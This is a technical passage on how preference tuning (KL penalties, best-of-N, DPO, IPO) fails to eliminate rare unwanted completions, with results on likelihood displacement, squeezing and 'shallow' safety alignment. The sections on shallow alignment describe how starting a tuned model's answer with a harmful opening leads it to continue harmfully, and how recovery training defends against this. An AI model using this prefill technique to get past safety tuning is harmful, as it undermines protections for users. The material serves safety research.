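A developer can also specify a truncated target directly. If a program can mark each answer as pass or fail, the filtered target gives every failing answer a probability of zero and scales up the passing ones without changing their proportions. This target has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model of any distribution that contains only passing answers. Korbak and colleagues' rule for a dialogue system that must never curse has this form. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same target for training models on problems with checkable answers. The filter only defines what the model should learn and does not check a deployed model's output.

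KL-penalised training approaches this target as β goes to zero. Give passing answers a reward of 1 and failing answers 0, and let p be the share of failing answers in the reference model. After tilting, their share is

p exp(−1/β) / (1 − p + p exp(−1/β))

Kruszewski and colleagues prove that this quantity is also the total variation distance between the tilted model and the filtered target, and that it vanishes in the limit. A β of about 0.054 is enough to reduce failures to one in a billion on a prompt where 10% of answers fail before tuning, and about 0.033 is enough where 99.99% do. With Pearson's penalty, the strengths needed to remove failures on the two prompts differed by a factor of 9,000.

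When β = 0, the objective is just the average reward, so any distribution that contains only passing answers maximises it. These distributions include the filtered target, but also a model that always repeats a single passing answer. Training without a KL penalty, which Kruszewski and colleagues describe as a common choice for checkable problems, therefore has truncated solutions but no term that preserves the variety of passing answers. With graded rewards, the tilted model keeps only the highest-scoring completions as β approaches zero, so good answers that score slightly lower disappear along with the bad ones.

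Latham and Moharrami consider objectives that maximise one reward under a KL penalty while requiring a second reward, such as a safety score, to reach a minimum average. The solution is again a tilted reference model. Its exponent includes the second reward with a finite weight, so this limit on average behaviour, unlike a filter, leaves every completion with some probability. If the requirement allows harm in 0.1% of answers, and the model would otherwise exceed that, exactly 0.1% of the optimal model's answers are harmful. Latham and Moharrami stress that the guarantee applies only to the average over prompts, not to any particular prompt or answer.

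### Best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from a model, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. If every bad answer scores below every good one, the procedure returns a bad answer only when all N draws are bad. If the model gives a bad answer with probability p > 0, this happens with probability p^N, which is above zero for every finite N. For p = 0.1, it is one in ten thousand at N = 4 and one in a hundred million at N = 8.

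With a pass/fail score and random tie-breaking, best-of-N produces a mixture of the filtered target, with weight 1 − p^N, and the reference model's failing answers, with weight p^N, where p is the probability that a single answer from the reference model fails. A tilted model mixes the same two parts, so N has a role similar to that of 1/β. But best-of-N needs far more draws where good answers are rare. If 99.99% of answers are bad, it still returns a bad one 99% of the time at N = 100 and 37% at N = 10,000. Developers can avoid the extra draws on each request by training a model to imitate the selected answers, but the training target still contains bad answers with probability p^N.

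The p^N formula assumes that the reward model ranks every bad answer correctly. An overrated bad answer is selected whenever it appears among the draws, and the chance of that is at most N times its original probability. In the example with one overrated answer per million bad ones, the total share of bad answers is about 10⁻⁷ × N + 0.1^N. This share is lowest at N = 7, at about 8 in ten million, and then rises in proportion to N. Because of the N-fold limit, best-of-N is less sensitive to rare scoring errors than tilting with a small β, although with a large enough N it selects overrated answers too.

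### Unanimous preferences

The KL penalty does not keep a completion's probability above zero if the reward gap is infinite, and ordinary preference data can imply such a gap. If annotators always prefer completion A to completion B, the Bradley–Terry gap that fits their choices is infinite, so the factor exp(−gap/β) is zero however large β is. The ideal solution then gives B a probability of zero, even if B is only slightly worse.

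Unanimous preferences are common because many preference datasets contain only one judgement for each pair. DPO fits the tuned model directly to these judgements. Its loss for a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two completions' log-ratios grows. The preferred completion's probability cannot exceed one, so the gap can grow without limit only if the rejected completion's probability goes to zero.

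The loss flattens out as the odds of the rejected completion fall. With β = 0.1, it is 0.69 at the start of training, 0.22 once those odds have fallen by a factor of a million, and 0.01 after a factor of 10²⁰. RLHF with a separate reward model is less prone to the problem, since the reward model outputs finite rewards and the floor from the previous section still applies. The size of those rewards depends on how the developers train the reward model.

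The weakness lies in replacing judgements about pairs of completions with a number for each completion. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues identify this step as one of two important approximations in RLHF in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They define a more general objective, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) sets out. The objective applies a function Ψ to the probability P that people prefer one completion to another, averages the result and subtracts a KL penalty. If Ψ(P) = log(P/(1 − P)), then Ψ(P) is the Bradley–Terry reward gap, which is infinite at P = 1.

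Identity preference optimisation, or IPO, uses Ψ(P) = P instead, which never exceeds 1. According to *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), its purpose was to reduce overfitting in methods that rely on a formula such as Bradley–Terry's. The IPO loss for a pair is

(β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] − 1/2)²

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, but IPO's loss is lowest when the gap is one half and rises beyond that. For a unanimous preference, the rejected completion's odds relative to the preferred one therefore fall by a factor of exp(1/(2β)). With β = 0.1 this factor is about 148, which would reduce the probability of a completion with a single competitor from 10% to 0.075%. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* reports a small synthetic experiment in which DPO could overfit and IPO did not.

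IPO thus shrinks the probability of a rejected answer instead of truncating it, which helps when the labels are noisy or the rejected answer was nearly as good as the preferred one. It helps less when the rejected answer was dangerous. A single comparison shows only which answer won, so both losses treat a dangerous answer the same as a slightly clumsy one. DPO pushes the probability of both towards zero, and IPO sets the same finite gap for both.

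### How closely a network can match a truncated target

A softmax network gives every answer a positive probability, so it can only approximate a filtered target. The result depends on how the training objective measures the difference between the two. Reverse KL, KL(tuned ‖ target), averages over the tuned model's answers. It is infinite if the model gives any failing answer positive probability, because the target gives that answer zero probability. Forward KL, KL(target ‖ tuned), averages over the target's answers, all of which pass. It becomes large if the model gives some of them very low probability, but it increases very little if the model puts a small share of its probability on failing answers.

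Ordinary KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL to the tilted distribution. This divergence is finite because the tilted distribution has full support. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers sample answers from the original model, discard the failures and train on the rest, which minimises forward KL to the filtered target. Kruszewski and colleagues built a method that uses α-divergences, here measured from the filtered target, to move from forward KL at α = 0 towards reverse KL as α approaches 1.

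They also proved that for α between 0 and 1, the divergence splits into a part that depends only on the share of failing answers and a part that depends on the proportions among the passing ones. If 1% of answers fail, the first part is about 0.01 at α = 0 and about 10 at α = 0.999. Objectives near forward KL therefore penalise the last failures only weakly.

A toy case in the same paper shows that the choice of divergence can reverse which of two models is closer to the target. A model has three answers with almost equal probabilities, and only the first and third pass, so the filtered target probabilities are 50%, 0% and 50%. The untuned model fails 34% of the time. An alternative model with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% fails only 10% of the time but puts most of its probability on the first answer. The untuned model is closer to the target by forward KL, at 0.42 against 0.57, but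 further from it at α = 0.9, at 3.47 against 1.33.

Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check mathematical proofs. They used about 10,000 solvable problems for training and 200 others for testing, with 256 attempts at each test problem. Precision is the share of attempts that succeed, and coverage is the share of problems solved at least once. For comparison, they used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt.

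| Training | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| Forward KL (α = 0) | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.997 | 72.2% | 83.5% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0% | 81.0% |

The target distribution in every α-divergence run contained no failures, yet even the most precise model failed in 27.8% of its attempts. Part of this gap arose because the model was tested on new problems. Moving α towards 1 reduced the failures, but the models also lost some correct proofs. At α = 0.999, as with GRPO at β = 0, the trained model failed all 256 attempts on many problems that had been hard for the starting model. On one problem, the GRPO model produced the same proof in all 16 attempts.

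The gains in coverage are small: two percentage points on this test are four problems. The evidence also comes from one model and one kind of task. Still, coverage fell by 11 problems out of 200 under GRPO without a penalty, which fits the theory that training with objectives near reverse KL leaves part of the target uncovered. Kruszewski and colleagues add that looser adherence to the filter carries little risk in theorem proving but could be more concerning when such methods are used to align a model's behaviour. They leave open whether the divergences produce different models because their best achievable solutions differ or because gradient training follows a different path under each.

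## What gradient training does to rare completions

Training only approaches the ideal solution of its objective, in a limited number of small steps. At each step, software computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights improves the objective fastest, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. Ren and Sutherland (2024) note in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that most analyses of this kind of training look at its target or its end state, and they study the steps in between. Those steps can leave a rejected completion with far more or far less probability than the ideal solution gives it.

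### Why reinforcement learning slows down

Suppose a prompt has only two possible completions, a good one and a bad one whose reward is lower by Δ. Let p be the probability of the bad completion and z its score minus the good one's, so the softmax gives p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Without a KL penalty, the objective is the average reward, which equals the good completion's reward minus Δp.

A small increase in z raises p at the rate p(1 − p), the slope of the softmax. It therefore lowers the average reward at the rate Δp(1 − p), and gradient training moves z down at that speed:

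dz/dt = −Δp(1 − p)

Here t is training time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Multiplying by the slope once more gives the speed of p itself:

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × dz/dt = −Δp²(1 − p)²

When p is small, (1 − p)² is close to one, so 1/p grows by about Δ per unit of time. After long training, p is therefore about 1/(Δt), whatever its starting value. The times below are for Δ = 1 and a starting probability of 10%.

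| Probability of the bad completion | Training time needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 |
| One in a billion | 1,000,000,000 |

Each further tenfold reduction in the probability of a bad answer takes about ten times as long. A developer who has brought bad answers from 10% down to 0.1% would have to train a million times as long to reach one in a billion. Two effects slow training, each proportional to the completion's probability p. A rare completion hardly affects the average reward, so the gradient on its score is small. A given drop in its score also removes little probability, because there is little left to remove.

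A KL penalty slows progress further. It replaces Δ in the equation for z with Δ − βD, where D is the drop so far in the bad completion's log-odds, so z stops changing when D reaches Δ/β, at the tilted optimum. With Δ = 1, β = 0.1 and a starting probability of 10%, the bad completion's probability at that optimum is 5 × 10⁻⁶. After 10,000 units of training time, its probability is still at least 10⁻⁴, about 20 times the optimal value.

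Real training runs differ from this model in their details. GRPO, for example, divides rewards by their spread among the sampled answers to a prompt, so the speed no longer depends on Δ. But a group with no bad answers still doesn't push the model away from bad answers, so the 1/t pattern remains once they are rare. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, which can make the steps larger when gradients are small. The formula explains why a rare behaviour declines more slowly over time, but it cannot predict how long a particular run would need.

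### Completions that training never samples

The derivation above used the exact average over all completions. Nobody can compute that average for a language model, so reinforcement learning estimates it from samples. Even 10,000 samples have a 37% chance of missing a behaviour with probability 10⁻⁴, and developers seldom draw that many answers to one prompt. If a run draws 16 answers on each of ten passes through the data, it has a 1.6% chance of seeing the behaviour on a given prompt. If training never draws a completion, the score the reward model would have given it has no effect on it, however low.

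If every completion had its own separate score, training would never change the score of an unsampled completion. Its probability could still change, because the softmax divides by a sum over all completions. But if the sampled completions all received the same reward, no scores or probabilities would change.

All completions share the same weights, so a training step on one also shifts the others. Ren and Sutherland write the resulting change in another completion's log-probability as a product of three terms: the push that the loss exerts on the trained example's scores, a term describing the model's current probabilities, and the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a weight change that affects the trained example also affects the other one. For example, training a digit-recognition network on a handwritten 4 also raises the probability it assigns to the label "4"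 for images of a 9, which look similar.

They observed the same kind of spillover when they trained language models with DPO. Rephrased versions of a rejected response became less likely even though none occurred in the training data. Their probability fell more slowly than that of the rejected response, but faster than that of rephrased versions of the preferred response. Training against the insults that appear in samples should therefore also reduce similar insults that don't appear there.

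Spillover depends on which examples the network represents similarly, and these may not look similar to a person. When Ren and Sutherland trained models on example answers, the correct answer to one question also became more probable as an answer to a different question. They suggest this explains some of the false statements models make after such training. A developer has no particular reason to expect spillover to help with an unwanted behaviour unlike anything in the samples.

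Sampling can also push a rare behaviour below its ideal probability. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan study a model with an old behaviour and a new one, where the ideal solution keeps a share of each. If the batches contain no samples of the old behaviour, the updates can resemble training on the new behaviour alone, and the old share shrinks. They call this starvation, and show that adding old samples to the batches, with limits on their weight, prevents it without changing the objective. Starvation helps when the developer wants to remove the old behaviour, but only as a side effect of sampling.

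They also analyse supervised training on examples of the new behaviour only. The ideal solution gives the old behaviour a share of exactly zero. In their simplest case, where the two behaviours have no outputs in common, the loss is log(1/(1 − s)) plus a constant, where s is the old behaviour's share. If training adjusts the log-odds log(s/(1 − s)), then ds/dt = −s²(1 − s), and s again falls only as 1/t. Training can therefore reduce the old behaviour as slowly as reinforcement learning does, even when the ideal solution truncates it.

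### How DPO pushes on a listed response

DPO does not need to sample a bad completion to lower its probability, because the training data already contain it. For a pair with preferred completion w and rejected completion l, let m be the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, which is β times the difference between the two completions' log-ratios. One training step moves the weights in the direction

β σ(−m) × [∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l)]

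where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights. The first term in the brackets raises the preferred completion and the second lowers the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) sets the strength of both. It starts at one half for every pair and declines as the model separates the two completions further than the reference model did.

How strongly DPO pushes down a rejected completion does not depend on how rare the completion already is, only on how its probability has changed relative to the reference model. If a completion with probability 10⁻⁹ appears in a training pair, it gets the same initial weight as one with probability 10%, whereas in reinforcement learning it would almost never enter the gradient.

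In the example with two completions, the bracket lowers z at the rate dz/dt = −βσ(−m). With β = 0.1, the first tenfold fall in the bad completion's odds takes about 49 units of training time, whatever the starting odds. Reinforcement learning with Δ = 1 takes about 95 units to reduce the bad completion's probability from 10% to 1%, and nine billion to reduce it from one in a billion to one in ten billion.

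The push fades slowly, at the same rate as the loss flattens. With β = 0.1, it still has 40% of its initial strength after the odds have fallen by a factor of a million. In long training, the odds fall roughly as training time t to the power −1/β, which is t⁻¹⁰ here, compared with t⁻¹ for reinforcement learning. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a paper on models that take images as well as text, reports that DPO's built-in weight often fails to switch off the push on "easy negatives", which are rejected responses to which the model already assigns very low probability.

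DPO does not directly change the probability of a bad completion that appears in no training pair, so its effect on rare completions depends heavily on where the pairs come from. In off-policy training, people or other models wrote the responses, and both responses in a pair may be improbable under the model being tuned. In on-policy training, that model generated the responses, so they were already fairly likely, and very rare behaviours are usually missing from the pairs.

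The loss also doesn't determine whether each response in a pair becomes more or less likely. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the loss specifying only the difference between the two. If the preferred response becomes a hundred times less likely and the rejected one a million times less likely, the loss falls. The probability that both have lost must then go to responses that nobody compared.

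### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the likelihood of preferred responses while the loss improves. In the simplest case they could construct, the prompt contained a statement and the model had to answer with a single token whether it agreed. After supervised training on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on one prompt and one pair of tokens. The probabilities below show the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

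| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
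| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

A shift from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless, but the shift from "No" to "Yes" reversed the answer even though both completions in the training pair meant no.

Training a language model to prefer "No" to "Never" also changes the scores of other tokens, because each token's score is the inner product of its own vector with the same hidden vector. Training shifts the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which raises the score of every token whose vector has a positive inner product with that difference.

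Suppose each token's vector is a single number that measures how affirmative it is: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". "No" minus "Never" is +0.5, so training moves the hidden number upwards. If it rises by 0.5, the score of "Never" falls by 0.75, that of "No" falls by 0.5, and that of "Yes" rises by 0.5. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" has become more likely.

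For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar the network's hidden representations of the two responses in a pair are. It sums the hidden vectors along each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum. When they trained models on groups of 512 pairs from a public preference dataset, groups with a higher score always showed a larger fall in the preferred responses' probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a predictor, did not predict the size of the fall.

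They then took two models that already refused many unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and sampled two answers from each model to every prompt in a set of such requests. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both answers were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs was meant to increase refusals, but the share of refusals on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts.

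For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training lowered one refusal relative to another, much as it had lowered "Never" relative to "No". Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected similarity prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less.

The experiment used small models and a dataset full of near-identical pairs, so it is weak evidence of how often displacement causes harm in commercial training. It does show that the behaviour a developer wanted to reduce can become more common even as the loss falls and rejected responses become rarer.

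### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland describe a related effect that comes from the softmax. A step that lowers one token's log-probability reduces that token's score by the step size times one minus its probability. It raises every other token's score by the step size times that token's own probability, so the most likely of them gets the largest increase. The table shows one large step, of size 1, on an invented distribution where token D is rejected.

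| Token | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | +0.80 | 88.7% |
| B | 15% | +0.15 | 8.7% |
| C | 4.9% | +0.049 | 2.6% |
| D (rejected) | 0.1% | −0.999 | 0.018% |

Token D loses less than a tenth of a percentage point, while A gains 8.7 points, nearly all from B and C, neither of which was the rejected token. Ren and Sutherland call this squeezing and show that it is stronger when the distribution is already concentrated on a few tokens and when the rejected token is already unlikely.

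In DPO, the upward push on the preferred response cancels this pattern at the first token where the two responses differ, but not at later tokens, where the preceding text is no longer the same in both responses.

To test the effect, they trained several models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters using off-policy DPO on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the probabilities of many kinds of response, including the preferred one, rephrased versions and random sentences, and all of them fell. To find where the probability had gone, they took the most probable next token at each position of the preferred response and summed those tokens' log-probabilities. The average sum rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data, a roughly 5 × 10²¹-fold increase in probability. Supervised training had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses themselves by less, from −130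 to −90.

When training pushes down a rare completion, squeezing raises the probability of whatever was already most likely at each position, even if it is unwanted. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain why some models start to repeat phrases after tuning.

The effect also occurs outside DPO. *SPS* (2026) describes it in reinforcement learning, where a negative update on a token with negligible probability barely changes that token's probability but moves probability from other unlikely tokens to the dominant ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends Ren and Sutherland's framework to GRPO, in which the effective learning rate varies by token.

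Ren and Sutherland weaken the squeezing by training the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer rare when DPO starts to push them down. Before DPO, this version was slightly worse than the ordinary one, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3.

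*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes weakening the gradient on a rejected response once its probability is very low, on the grounds that further suppression teaches the model little and damages the rest of the distribution. Using this method means accepting a small remaining probability, which may be sensible for a clumsy answer. If the answer is dangerous, the developer would have to decide how low its probability must be before the gradient is weakened.

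### Where in a response the change lies

Everything so far has treated a completion as a unit, but its probability is a product over tokens. For a harmful answer, one can split the product into an opening and the rest:

P(harmful answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Tuning can make harmful answers very rare just by making the model less likely to begin with a willing phrase. Suppose that before tuning, 10% of answers to a prompt begin with such a phrase, and 80% of those go on to give harmful content, so 8% of all answers are harmful. If tuning reduces the willing openings to one in a million and changes nothing else, the probability of a harmful answer to that prompt falls to 8 × 10⁻⁷, a 100,000-fold reduction. However, answers that begin with a willing phrase are still harmful 80% of the time.

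The same reduction could come from changes spread along the answer. Lowering the probability of each of 200 tokens by 7% multiplies the answer's probability by about 5 × 10⁻⁷. After the first ten tokens have been generated, the changes to the other 190 still multiply the probability of completing the answer by about one in a million. If the whole reduction had fallen on the first ten tokens, the probability of completing the answer after them would be unchanged.

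Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examined which of these patterns real tuning produces. They compared the tuned and untuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on harmful answers that another model had written to 330 requests. At each position, they gave both versions the request and the answer up to that point, and measured the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

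The tuned Llama model began 96.1% of its answers to the 330 requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the tuned Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable". The untuned models gave harmful answers 68.6% and 85.4% of the time, but only 2.1% and 1.0% of the time when the researchers started their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety tuning therefore mostly had to make the models begin a refusal, since they had already learned how to continue one in pre-training.

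#### Why the change stays near the start

Tilting doesn't change the relative probabilities of completions that score alike. So if all the continuations of a harmful opening score equally badly, their distribution given that opening is the same as in the reference model. Young (2026) proves a similar result for gradients in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, showing that they concentrate on the positions where the harm is decided and vanish after them.

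The tilted optimum changes what follows a harmful opening if some continuations break off and refuse. Suppose that 1% of continuations do this and score 10β above the others. Under the tilted optimum, 99.6% of continuations would then refuse. Reinforcement learning is unlikely to reach this optimum, because it has to sample the opening before it can reward a refusal that follows it. If the opening has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 samples have about a 1% chance of including it.

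Qi and colleagues give the same explanation for RLHF and add that people who write example answers do not naturally begin a harmful reply and then refuse. The trained network is therefore further from the ideal solution after a harmful opening than at the start of an answer.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation that also covers supervised training and DPO. The gradient through a softmax is small wherever the model already gives one token nearly all the probability. Once a refusal has begun, the untuned model can predict much of the rest, so training on those later tokens changes little. The later tokens of a harmful answer are similarly predictable, so DPO's gradient against that answer acts mainly on its opening. They prove that if the untuned model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient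 at those positions is at most proportional to the square root of 2ε.

Their measurements support a weaker version of the assumption. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but Lyu and colleagues describe the values as around 0.5, far from certainty. With ε = 0.5, the bound no longer restricts the gradient. The theorem therefore identifies a plausible mechanism but does not predict the size of the effect.

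Other causes may also contribute. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) points out that early tokens are part of the context for every later prediction, so the parameters associated with them receive gradient from many terms of the loss. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, finds that in the training data, the features that distinguish preferred responses are often concentrated in the early tokens.

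#### Training the model to recover

To supply the missing examples, Qi and colleagues built 256, each from a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of them the refusal came immediately after the request, and in the other half it came after between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on these examples, mixed with ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

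The retrained model's KL divergence from the untuned model rose at later positions. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were in place, the original model went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and the retrained model did so in 2.8%. With forty tokens in place, the rates were 57.0% and 4.5%. The win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly after retraining, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

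Lyu and colleagues repeated the test on the same model with longer stretches of harmful text. After ordinary refusal training, the rate of harmful continuations was 75.3% with 25 harmful tokens in place and 84.3% with 100. Recovery training in the style of Qi and colleagues, using 50-token openings, reduced these rates to 3.8% and 20.9%. It worked less well when the harmful text came in the middle of a refusal, with rates between 18.4% and 34.3%. Training on harmful text at many positions lowered those rates to between 2.7% and 5.9%, but did no better than training on openings alone when the harmful text came first. The models seem to have learned to recover mostly from the kinds of interruption they trained on.

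#### Later tests with other training methods

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the concentration is common but depends on the method. *A2D* (2025) examined two diffusion language models, which fill in the positions of a text over many steps and not necessarily from left to right. Their divergence from the untuned model was high in the earliest steps and then quickly faded, whatever order they filled the positions in. In these models, the divergence depends on how early the model commits to a token rather than how near the token is to the start of the sentence.

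*ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request and commit to a decision before replying. The divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. This fits Young's account, in which the change is concentrated wherever the outcome is decided. *SAVeR²* (2026), however, trained reasoning models on safety and found that divergence stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general prompts.

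*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly tuning suppressed each token in 200 rejected responses. Between positions 20 and 100, ordinary DPO suppressed tokens by an average of 3.3 across three models, and a version that trained in stages suppressed them by 9.0. Ordinary DPO thus did suppress later tokens, but training in stages almost tripled the effect.

A high divergence at later positions shows that training changed the predictions there, but showing that the change makes answers safer requires a behavioural test like the ones above. Even where divergence is low, the network may still represent whether the text is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of responses and examined the network's internal vectors at those markers. The vectors separated harmful text from harmless text more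 clearly when the markers were further into a response. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary tokens the model had just generated.

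## Evidence from tasks with checkable answers

Measuring how far real training departs from the ideal solution is laborious when the behaviour is an insult or bad advice, because somebody has to judge every answer. For mathematics problems, puzzles and programming tasks, a program can compare each answer with the known solution or run code against tests. Researchers can therefore draw thousands of answers to each question, before and after training, and count the correct ones.

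These experiments use reinforcement learning that gives an answer a reward of 1 if the program accepts it and 0 otherwise. This rewards correctness rather than human preference, so it isn't preference tuning. The training also often uses a weak KL penalty or none. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the penalty as optional. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how rare a rejected reply becomes after RLHF, but they do test whether rare completions end up with the probabilities given by the tilting formula.

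### Success within k attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. To estimate it for one question, researchers draw n answers, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. They then compute the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 1,000 answers are correct, pass@100 is 19%.

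Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for large k mostly depends on how many questions the model can solve at all. Which model scores higher can therefore depend on k. Suppose a test has ten questions. The model before tuning, which these papers call the base model, solves each one 5% of the time. The tuned model solves eight of them 60% of the time and the other two 0.01% of the time. With one attempt per question, the tuned model leads by 48% to 5%. The base model overtakes the tuned model at 32 attempts and leads by 99.9% to 80.3% at 128.

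Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared publicly released models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six mathematics tests. The tuned models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every test. A 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems on the Minerva test than its tuned version at 128 attempts. Programming and visual reasoning tasks gave similar results. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes a model more efficient at finding answers it could already reach, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

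Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' successes. Answers in AIME, an American school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to questions that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, an easier test, the base model gave at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 such questions it had solved. On AIME, it did so for 5 of 6. Most of these successes were therefore not lucky guesses, although the sample is small.

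### A loss that tilting cannot produce

The tilting formula predicts that training will make reachable answers more likely, but not that it will put some of them out of reach. With rewards of 0 and 1, tilting multiplies the probability of every correct completion of a prompt by the same factor,

exp(1/β) / (1 − c + c exp(1/β))

where c is now the base model's probability of answering correctly. This factor is never below one. Wu and colleagues prove that expected pass@k therefore cannot fall, whatever k is.

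The predicted gains are also very large. If the base model solves a question once in 1,024 attempts on average, the tilted model with β = 0.1 solves it 96% of the time. An ideally tuned model would solve on its first attempt nearly everything that the base model solves in a thousand attempts. In Yue and colleagues' comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, the tuned models' pass@1 was well below the base model's pass@256 for all six.

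Some shortfall is unsurprising, because the formula applies to each prompt separately and the models had to generalise from their training questions to test questions that had earned them no reward in training. But poor generalisation would only leave the probability of a correct answer unchanged. If pass@k falls, training has lowered that probability on some questions.

### Questions kept, lost and gained

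A model's overall pass@k can stay the same even when the questions it solves change. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, a model solved 12 of 50 language questions both before and after training, but only 10 of the 12 were the same. They therefore sorted questions into four groups: kept (both models solve it at least once), gained (only the tuned model does), lost (only the base model does) and neither. The retention rate is the share of the base model's solved questions that the tuned model still solves, or kept / (kept + lost). The discovery rate is the share of the tuned model's solved questions that are new, or gained / (kept + gained). The net change is (gained − lost) / (kept + gained + lost).

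These measures count the questions a model can solve rather than individual completions, so a question counts as kept even if the tuned model has lost nine of ten ways to solve it.

Wu and colleagues drew 4,096 or 8,192 answers per mathematics question in most comparisons, and 1,024 or 2,048 for tasks such as factual questions, science problems and programming. They drew only 256 for OLMo-2.

| Tuned model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Neither | Retention |
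|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 | 94% |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 93% |
| AceReason 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 98% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 97% |
| AceReason 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 99% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 99% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 | 88% |
| OVR 7B (text and images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 | 99% |

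Most questions remain solvable, but losses exceed gains in every row. The imbalance is far too large to be due to chance for the two ProRL models, but Phi-4's 23 losses against 16 gains and OVR's 4 against 3 could easily come from drawing a different set of samples.

The losses are clearest in some puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated tasks. The table compares the first ProRL model with its base model.

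| Task | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Base, 1,024 attempts | ProRL, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting animals' legs | 4% | 28% | 40% | 30% |
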